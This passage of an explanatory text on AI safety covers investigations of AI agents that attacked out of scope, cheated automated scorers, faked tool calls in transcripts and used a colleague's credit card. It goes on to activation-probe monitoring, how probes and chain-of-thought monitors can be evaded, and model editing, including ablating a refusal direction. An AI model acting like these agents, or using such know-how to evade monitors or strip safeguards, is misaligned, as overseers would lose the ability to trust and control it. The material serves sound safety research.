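Investigators can still learn a lot about the cause from a transcript. The agents wrote openly that the attack was out of scope. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. The designers of the exercise estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, and it has some experimental support, because Anthropic's research model quit a broken task as soon as it was allowed to. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the obvious comparison for its model, which is to give the same agents only solvable tasks.

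The transcripts were also open to doubt. At least 96 of them contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to spot. Because most transcripts were very long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, do much of the reading. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

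According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that later investigations go further, with independent researchers asking whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

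### Looking for the origin in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, but they lacked the training data to test this. Anthropic, which had such data, began by using AI classifiers to search its reinforcement learning records for biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2–4% of episodes across five models. A model would typically recognise a rule and then argue that breaking it was fine because the automatic tests wouldn't check.

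The excuse from the PyPI incident, that the surroundings were simulated, was much rarer. Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Most of these were computer-use tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Part of the problem is that the model could learn to make this excuse in training, where its surroundings were always simulated.

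If training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more frequent as training went on. Its frequency fell or stayed flat in every model, which is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. However, a habit that doesn't grow during training might still show up in a worse form in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Its best evidence comes from changing the training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment environments. These include tasks made impossible for a legitimate reason, in which the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with the extra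 environments about 2.8.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without. It chose the version without them, partly because staff found it more usable. It now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. But the two versions also differed in a penalty for unnecessary questions, and the later experiment used a broader set of environments than the one Anthropic had left out. The experiment shows that more of this training reduces the fault, but not what produced it, since the fault was already there in the midway copy.

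Another experiment tried to create a similar failure. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Training that encourages reward hacking can therefore produce this kind of attack, but determining whether it did so in OpenAI's model would require examining OpenAI's training records.

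Mistranslated prompts were much easier to trace because a search can find their pattern, an English question followed by a Russian answer. Biased reasoning has no such pattern, so an AI classifier has to judge each case against a loose definition. Milder versions of it also appear in every model Anthropic examined, including the ones that behaved far better than Mythos 5.

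## Monitoring a deployed model through its activations

The investigations into the 2026 break-ins began after models had already entered real systems. A monitor is meant to flag problems earlier, while the model is working or even before it answers. In one common design, a second language model evaluates the conversation. An activation monitor instead runs a probe on the monitored model's activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

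### From probe to monitor

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work took six steps:

1. They collected labelled examples. Cybersecurity experts labelled attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The team added ordinary chat and coding traffic with personal details removed.
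2. They chose a layer from the middle of the model.
3. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on separate validation examples.
4. They chose a way to pool the probe's scores for individual tokens into one score for the whole prompt.
5. They set the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.
6. They decided what an alarm would trigger.

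Pooling turned out to matter a great deal. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the obvious choice is the average. Another is the highest average over any ten tokens in a row:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad s_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j$$

Suppose every token of a 50-token attack request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average score is 2. If the user pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to almost −1, and a monitor that uses the average misses the attack. The rolling score is 5 in both cases. But taking a maximum also gives a long prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cross the threshold by accident. One probe that relied on single highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues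 selected uses the rolling method and gives extra weight to the tokens it has learned to attend to.

The threshold depends on how the developer weighs different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The right balance also depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm leaves a customer without an answer if it blocks the reply, but uses only a little computing time if it sends the prompt for a second check.

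A language model that reads every exchange can double the cost of a service if it is as capable as the model it monitors. The Gemini probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models tested against them. The weighted average of all the test errors was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite.

### When harmful exchanges are rare

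Imagine a service that handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful exchanges and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful exchanges, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If $p$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

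$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00095$$

or about one in 1,050. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Even confirming such a rate would take more than 300,000 harmless exchanges without a single false alarm.

A larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine if the fault were common. In the medical conversations where simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis, models gave in 23.2% of the time. If the monitor had the same error rates there, about 97% of its alarms would be genuine.

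For rare harms, the usual remedy is to let a cheap probe screen everything and send only its alarms to a costlier check. Suppose the second stage is a language model that confirms 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives. Its false-alarm rate then determines how much work is left for people:

| Stage | Exchanges read | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 |
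| Language model with 1% false alarms | About 10,000 | 8.6 | 100 |
| Language model with 14% false alarms | About 10,000 | 8.6 | 1,400 |

With 1% false alarms at the second stage, roughly one alarm in 13 is genuine, and a small team could review the alarms. But that figure assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The harmless exchanges that set off the probe are mostly the ones that look harmful, so the language model will be more prone to misjudge them too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. With 14% false alarms at the second stage, only about one alarm in 165 is genuine.

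The second stage also can't recover anything the first stage missed, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for the probe and accept more false alarms from it. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system cleared prompts with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores, and sent the rest to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

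### From planted triggers to deception

In 2024, Anthropic built near-perfect probes for models with a planted trigger. Two examples were enough to build one, the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" The method found nothing in a control model without the planted fault. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent things in these models' activations. The researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the fault, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might look different.

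Work in 2025 studied behaviour that nobody had tied to a trigger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple honest and dishonest statements and tested them on more realistic cases where Llama-3.3-70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence. In a service where deception was as rare as harm is in the worked example, the 1% false alarm rate would produce the same 10,000 false alarms.

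*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used the same model to look for conversations that could lead to serious harm. Its probes were trained on artificial conversations, but on real ones they performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation. It also proposed using probes as a first stage, before a monitor that needs more computation.

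Agents that use tools over many steps are harder to monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Gemini agents working under pressure, replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, and 18.9% at 1%. The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate is a much more informative measure of a monitor than AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, including many that would be useless in practice.

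False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each harmless turn has an independent 2% chance of setting off the probe, an agent that takes 50 harmless turns has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Because GLM was reading Gemini's transcripts, the result shows what a second model can recognise in a transcript, but it gives little evidence about whether Gemini's own activations would reveal something the transcript left out.

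### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to make better monitors than plain probes. If a detector relied on a few readable features, people could check what it was responding to, and it might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in March 2025 with detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts.

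A plain probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Detectors limited to a small set of autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information needed for detection.

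These results count against using autoencoders as monitors, but they don't show that the features are wrong. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector, because a fault may not correspond to a handful of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts researchers have already chosen but are powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A monitor nearly always looks for something chosen in advance, which favours the plain probe.

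By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's plan to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment.

### Probes in production

Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They deliberately tested probes on different kinds of prompt from those in the training data. For example, the selected probe was trained only on short prompts but tested on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

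| Test prompts | Linear probe with averaging | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attack requests** | | | |
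| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The averaging probe looked acceptable on short prompts but missed nearly every attack request in long ones, a failure that a developer who tested only on short prompts would not have found. Better pooling fixed most of this, but the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns, roughly twice as many as Flash missed. No probe or language model was best on every kind of prompt.

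These figures come from research datasets and an older model, so they are not the deployed system's error rates. The base-rate problem also remains, since a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach to blocking misuse. Its *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens all traffic using little compute, sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more, and combines that classifier's output with a probe's. The system used a fortieth as much compute as running a single classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. If only 10 exchanges in a million were harmful, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistakes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) paired this system with Google's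 because both systems reduced compute as well as errors by combining probes with classifiers.

Misuse is relatively easy to target, since experts can write examples of harmful requests. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, offers some encouraging evidence on misbehaviour that starts with the model. Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple artificial coding examples and found a direction associated with cheating on a task. Probes for this direction caught cheating that language models missed when they read the written reasoning.

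Goodfire reports cheating in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, though it defines cheating broadly enough to include reproducing a known solution from memory. When cheating is this common, false alarms are a much smaller problem than in a public chat service. Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause training runs and to find the impossible tasks and faulty scoring that encourage cheating.

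### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For several years, the most useful such evidence has been the chain of thought. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the incident is therefore a reason to turn monitors on, not evidence that they failed.

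*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring works. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it has to write down intermediate steps when a problem is hard. Models also struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to. According to the paper, this could change if the text drifts away from readable English, if training puts direct or indirect pressure on what the model writes, or if new designs let models reason in activations without writing the steps down.

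Leading models now show signs of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that a model is hiding anything, since a model that can do more work internally needs to write less. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that Astra has a new architecture which could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

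Training can also weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

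Activation monitors are attractive because they don't need the model to write anything down. But training them requires labelled examples, which usually come from what a model wrote or did. A fault that never appears in text is hard to label, so researchers have to train the monitor on artificial examples and hope that it also detects real faults.

### Training against an internal monitor

If a probe can detect cheating, an obvious next step is to penalise the model during training whenever the probe fires. This carries the same kind of risk as Google's accidental penalty, because the model can avoid being penalised either by behaving better or by misbehaving with activations that the probe doesn't detect. A linear probe measures only $w^\top h$, the part of the activation along one direction, and models can often hold the same information in more than one form. Moving that information to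 another direction may take a smaller change to the model than removing a shortcut that earns reward.

The strength of this pressure depends on the training method. Some methods calculate how each weight affects the probe's score and adjust the weights to lower it. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a reward for each attempt, so the model must first, by chance, misbehave without triggering the probe. That should happen less often, but training will reinforce it when it does.

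Experiments have found that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector that reads activations to help label answers for training. With one reinforcement learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when training kept the model close enough to its starting point. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, though only when the researchers had access to the probe or controlled the training.

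*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that detectors that survived this kind of pressure could help make models honest as well as catch dishonest ones. That condition is hard to meet. Until someone shows that a particular detector meets it, using alarms to repair faulty training tasks seems safer than penalising the model for them. Some pressure would remain even then, because developers who discard the versions of a model that set off the most alarms also select for versions whose deception the probe can't detect. A developer could check for this by keeping a second monitor, built from different examples, that never influences training or the choice of model.

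### How much Anthropic relies on its monitors

People and models can evade every kind of monitor, including probes and language models that read text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One reason to use such tools selectively is the compute they need. The natural language autoencoder built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generates so much text for each activation that it is better suited to examining exchanges already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute. It also invents details, so an alarm based on its descriptions is a reason to look for other evidence before acting. When the monitor raises no alarm, the developer still needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access.

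## Repairing a fault by changing the model's internals

A monitor can block a bad answer, but the fault that produced it stays in the model. Removing the fault requires changing what the model computes, and interpretability findings can suggest where to make the change. Developers can alter activations while the model runs, remove a component, rewrite some of the weights, or change the training. The table lists these repairs from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

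| Repair | What changes | Access needed | Faults it suits | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Control of the running model | Tendencies that vary in degree, such as flattery | Stop adding the vector |
| Ablation | A feature, head or direction disappears | Control of the running model, or its weights for a permanent version | Reliance on a cue the model should ignore | Restore the component |
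| Weight editing | A small share of the weights | Weights | A wrong fact, or a subject the model shouldn't know about | Reload the old weights |
| Changed training | Potentially every weight | Training data, rewards and enough computing power | Faults that training taught, especially ones that take many forms | Retrain from an earlier version |

### Steering while the model runs

Steering, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, adds $\alpha v$ to an activation, with a negative $\alpha$ to push the model away from whatever the direction $v$ represents. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can use a different strength for each customer or switch it off immediately.

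The vector usually comes from comparing two sets of activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated this comparison for character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain description of the trait. For sycophancy, the steps are roughly these:

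1. A language model turns the description into opposing instructions, such as "always agree with the user" and "correct the user's mistakes", and writes questions to go with them.
2. The model under repair answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, while researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers subtract the average activation for honest answers from the average for sycophantic ones. The difference is the persona vector.
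4. They try the vector at each layer and keep the layer where it changes the model's behaviour most.

Subtracting this vector during a consultation should make the medical chatbot less likely to give in. However, steering shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, whether or not the fault is present there. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and an activation's component along $v$ is 3 when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis and 0 when a patient asks about opening hours. With $\alpha = -3$, the first component falls to 0, as intended, but the second falls to −3, which may make the model disagree with the patient for no reason.

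One remedy is to gate the steering, which means applying it only when a probe indicates that the user is pressing a claim. The repair then does nothing in cases the probe misses, and it needlessly alters replies the probe wrongly flags.

### Removing a feature or direction

Ablation would set the component along $v$ to 0 for both patients. It uses the same subtraction as amnesic probing, but to change the model permanently rather than to test it. But if the component averages, say, 2 in ordinary conversation, setting it to 0 puts the model in an unusual state, so researchers often substitute the average.

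Ablation works best when a model relies on a cue that the task doesn't need. Samuel Marks and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with sparse feature circuits, which are made of sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads or layers. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to identify whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score well by detecting gender.

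To remove the shortcut, researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer. A person then read passages that activated the most influential features and marked the features unrelated to the task, such as those that responded to gendered words. Setting the marked features to zero made the classifier rely much more on the profession.

The usual remedy for such a shortcut is to collect examples that break the pattern, in this case male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues didn't need any, so their method is attractive when that data is unavailable or nobody knew about the shortcut in advance. It does need a feature for the cue and a person who can tell which features are irrelevant, which can be difficult in medicine. In a model that assesses chest pain, a feature for the patient's sex might look like a source of bias but be relevant, because sex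 affects how likely some heart conditions are and how they present.

A developer who is happy with an ablation can build it into the weights. Attention and the MLPs both write to the residual stream through a matrix $W$. With $v$ of length 1, the replacement

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W$$

produces the same output as before, minus its component along $v$. If the developer changes every matrix that writes to the stream in this way, including the one that supplies the starting vectors, the stream no longer contains anything along $v$, and the model runs on ordinary software.

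In 2024, Arditi and other researchers applied this edit to open chat models, using a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and the models mostly stopped refusing. A technique for removing faults can therefore also remove a safeguard, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't prevent others from using it that way.

### Rewriting a single fact

Steering and ablation are little use against a wrong fact. If the chatbot names the wrong antidote for one poison, there is no general tendency for a developer to correct. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single factual association by editing one matrix.

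Patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, led Meng and colleagues to the MLPs in the middle layers, which had their largest effect on the model's recall of a fact at the last token of the subject's name. They proposed that such an MLP works like a lookup table. In the MLP formula, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, they treat the wide vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ as a key $k$ that identifies the subject, and $W_2$, or $W$ for short, as the table. The product $Wk$ is then the value that the table returns for that key.

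To change the value for one key, they need new weights $W'$ for which $W'k = v$, where $v$ now stands for the wanted value instead of a steering direction. Many matrices meet that condition, so they choose the one that disturbs the rest of the table least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

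Write $C = KK^\top$, which records how often keys point in each direction. If the old weights were the best fit to the old table, they satisfy $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the condition introduces an unknown vector $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$W'C = VK^\top + \lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W' - W)C = \lambda k^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means that

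$$W' = W + \lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ and requiring the result to equal $v$ fixes $\lambda$, and the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The term $v - Wk$ is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one.

The formula needs a key and a value. In one example, Meng and colleagues wanted the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. For the key, they put the name after each of 50 short random passages and averaged the wide vector at the name's last token across the passages. For the value, they searched for an MLP output that made the model answer "Paris". During the search, they also kept the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it would still treat the Space Needle as the same kind of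 thing. They estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

The edit requires access to the weights but no retraining, and it doesn't slow the model down. Meng and colleagues intended it mainly as a test of their theory about where facts are stored. In their tests, edits worked best near the sites that patching had identified. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that, for individual facts, the layer with the strongest patching effect was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

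### How an edit reaches other facts

A small example shows what the edit does to keys that nobody meant to change. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the table returns every key unchanged. The developer wants the key $k = (1, 0)$ to return $v = (0, 1)$. The gap $v - Wk$ is $(-1, 1)$, the denominator is 1, and the new weights are

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

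The key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(0, 1)$, as intended, and the key $(0, 1)$ still returns itself because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$. It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. For any key $q$, the change in its value is

$$W'q - Wq = (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top q}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

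Related subjects are likely to have overlapping keys. Editing the antidote a model gives for one poison could therefore change the antidotes it gives for similar poisons, where an error might do just as much harm.

The matrix $C$ reduces this damage for common keys. Suppose that ordinary text uses the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ ten times as heavily as the direction at right angles to it. With that $C$, the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns about $(0.51, 0.89)$, much closer to its original value, but the key $(0, 1)$, which the first edit left unchanged, now returns about $(0.64, 0.36)$. The formula protects the keys that appear most often in the text used to estimate $C$, partly by allowing larger changes to rarer ones. Estimating $C$ from Wikipedia might therefore give too little protection to a medical model's knowledge of rare diseases.

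ROME also changes less than the word "fact" suggests. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so correcting both takes two edits. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model made up plausible details to fit, such as that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME handles only one fact at a time, though the same group developed a method for larger batches.

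This kind of edit is poorly suited to fixing the medical chatbot's sycophancy. The chatbot is sycophantic whatever disease a patient names, so there is no single subject whose key a developer could look up.

### Erasing a whole concept

Sometimes a developer wants a model to know nothing about a subject, such as how to enrich uranium. Changing the relevant facts one by one would require a list of everything the model knows about it. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, propose a method called PISCES, which uses sparse autoencoder features to find and edit the relevant weights. It relies on another way of reading an MLP. Each neuron has its own output vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how active its neuron is:

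$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Removing a concept from the vectors $v_i$ therefore removes it from whatever the MLP writes to the residual stream. Deleting whole vectors would be too crude, because most of them mix several concepts. PISCES takes them apart first:

1. For each feature of an autoencoder trained on the MLP's outputs, the method lists the words that the feature makes most and least likely. It selects features whose lists are full of words related to the concept, and a person checks the selection.
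2. It passes every output vector through the autoencoder's encoder to see how strongly the vector expresses the selected features.
3. It selects the vectors that express a feature strongly compared with the highest value found for that feature. If the highest value is 10 and the threshold is half of that, it edits only vectors that score 5 or more.
4. In those vectors, it replaces the feature's value with zero or a negative number, which suppresses the concept more strongly. It then rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the model.

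The third step exists because an autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly, so editing every vector would add thousands of small errors to parts of the model unrelated to the concept.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The edited models lost most of their ability to answer questions about the erased concept, though further training on related text restored some of it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a later comparison of erasure methods, notes that PISCES was designed to suppress what a model writes about a concept, and that its strength is clearest on open-ended questions. A model that no longer writes about a subject may still pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test.

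The method's success depended on whether the autoencoder had clean features for the concept. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had such features, and worse for uranium, which did not. This is a problem for safety, because developers are more likely to want to erase uranium than golf. Autoencoder features also vary between training runs, which becomes a practical problem when erasure depends on them.

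Gur-Arieh and colleagues prefer editing weights over steering with the same features. Steering can make a model's text less coherent, and running a large autoencoder during every reply adds a lot of computation. Anyone who has the weights can remove the steering. Editing the weights avoids that last problem, at least until someone trains the model again.

### A broad fault from narrow training

Training a model on a narrow task can cause faults in a much wider range of behaviour. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should rule over humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It can produce too many different harmful answers for a developer to correct each one individually.

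Later that year OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked features by how much more active they had become. They then steered with the top features to see which affected behaviour. The most influential feature normally fires on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model misbehave less. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a villainous persona that the model had already learned from its pretraining data.

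Steering against that feature would have been one possible repair. The researchers also found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. A developer could have tried this second repair without access to activations or knowledge of the feature. The feature helps explain why so little training was enough. If thousands of bad answers depend on one persona, weakening the persona should improve all of them. Knowing about the feature also lets the developer check afterwards whether it has become less active or the model has only learned to avoid the test questions.

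### Steering during training to prevent a fault

Developers can use persona vectors to prevent fine-tuning from causing such a change. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during training, so the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the data. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends.

As a simplified example, suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on records of consultations in which doctors were too quick to agree with their patients. To imitate those records, the model's activations need a component of 3 along the sycophancy vector, and they start at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the 3. If the company instead adds the 3 by steering during training, the activations already fit the data, so training does not push the weights in that direction. When the steering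 stops, the component returns to 0. If the steering added only 2, training would change the weights to supply the remaining 1, and the finished model would be slightly sycophantic.

The company has to know in advance which trait to guard against. The vector also has to capture the trait well, because the model can still learn any part of the sycophancy that lies along other directions. If a good bedside manner lies partly along the same direction, the model will learn less of that too.

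The same vector can help a developer to screen data before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues compared each training response $y$ with the response $\hat y$ that the model would have given to the same prompt, and measured the difference along the trait's direction:

$$\text{score} = \left(\bar h(y) - \bar h(\hat y)\right)^\top \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over a response. A high score means that training on the response would probably push the model towards the trait. The comparison with the model's own response matters because some prompts tend to make any model agree. A developer can remove the highest-scoring examples, but reading them first is safer because ordinary kindness may also score high on a sycophancy vector.

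### Finding the examples that taught the fault

A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for needs a broader search. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that develops the open Olmo models, described such a search by Goodfire. It concerned preference training, in which a model sees pairs of responses and learns to produce more responses like the preferred one. A preference dataset contains hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and nobody can tell from reading a few what a model will learn from the whole set.

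Preference training had made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and measured whether the fault shrank and the model kept its other improvements.

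The method, predictive data debugging, estimates which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or suppress before the full training run. It also found a change that an evaluator would have had no reason to test for. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is trivial, but a method that can find it without anyone specifying what to look for might also find a dangerous change that nobody anticipated.

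Correcting the training data has an advantage over correcting the finished model, because it removes the source of the fault instead of counteracting its effects. But it requires the training data, the training recipe and intermediate versions of the model, and Ai2 is unusual in publishing all of them. Most developers of leading models keep these private, so only they, or people they give access to, could do the same work on those models.

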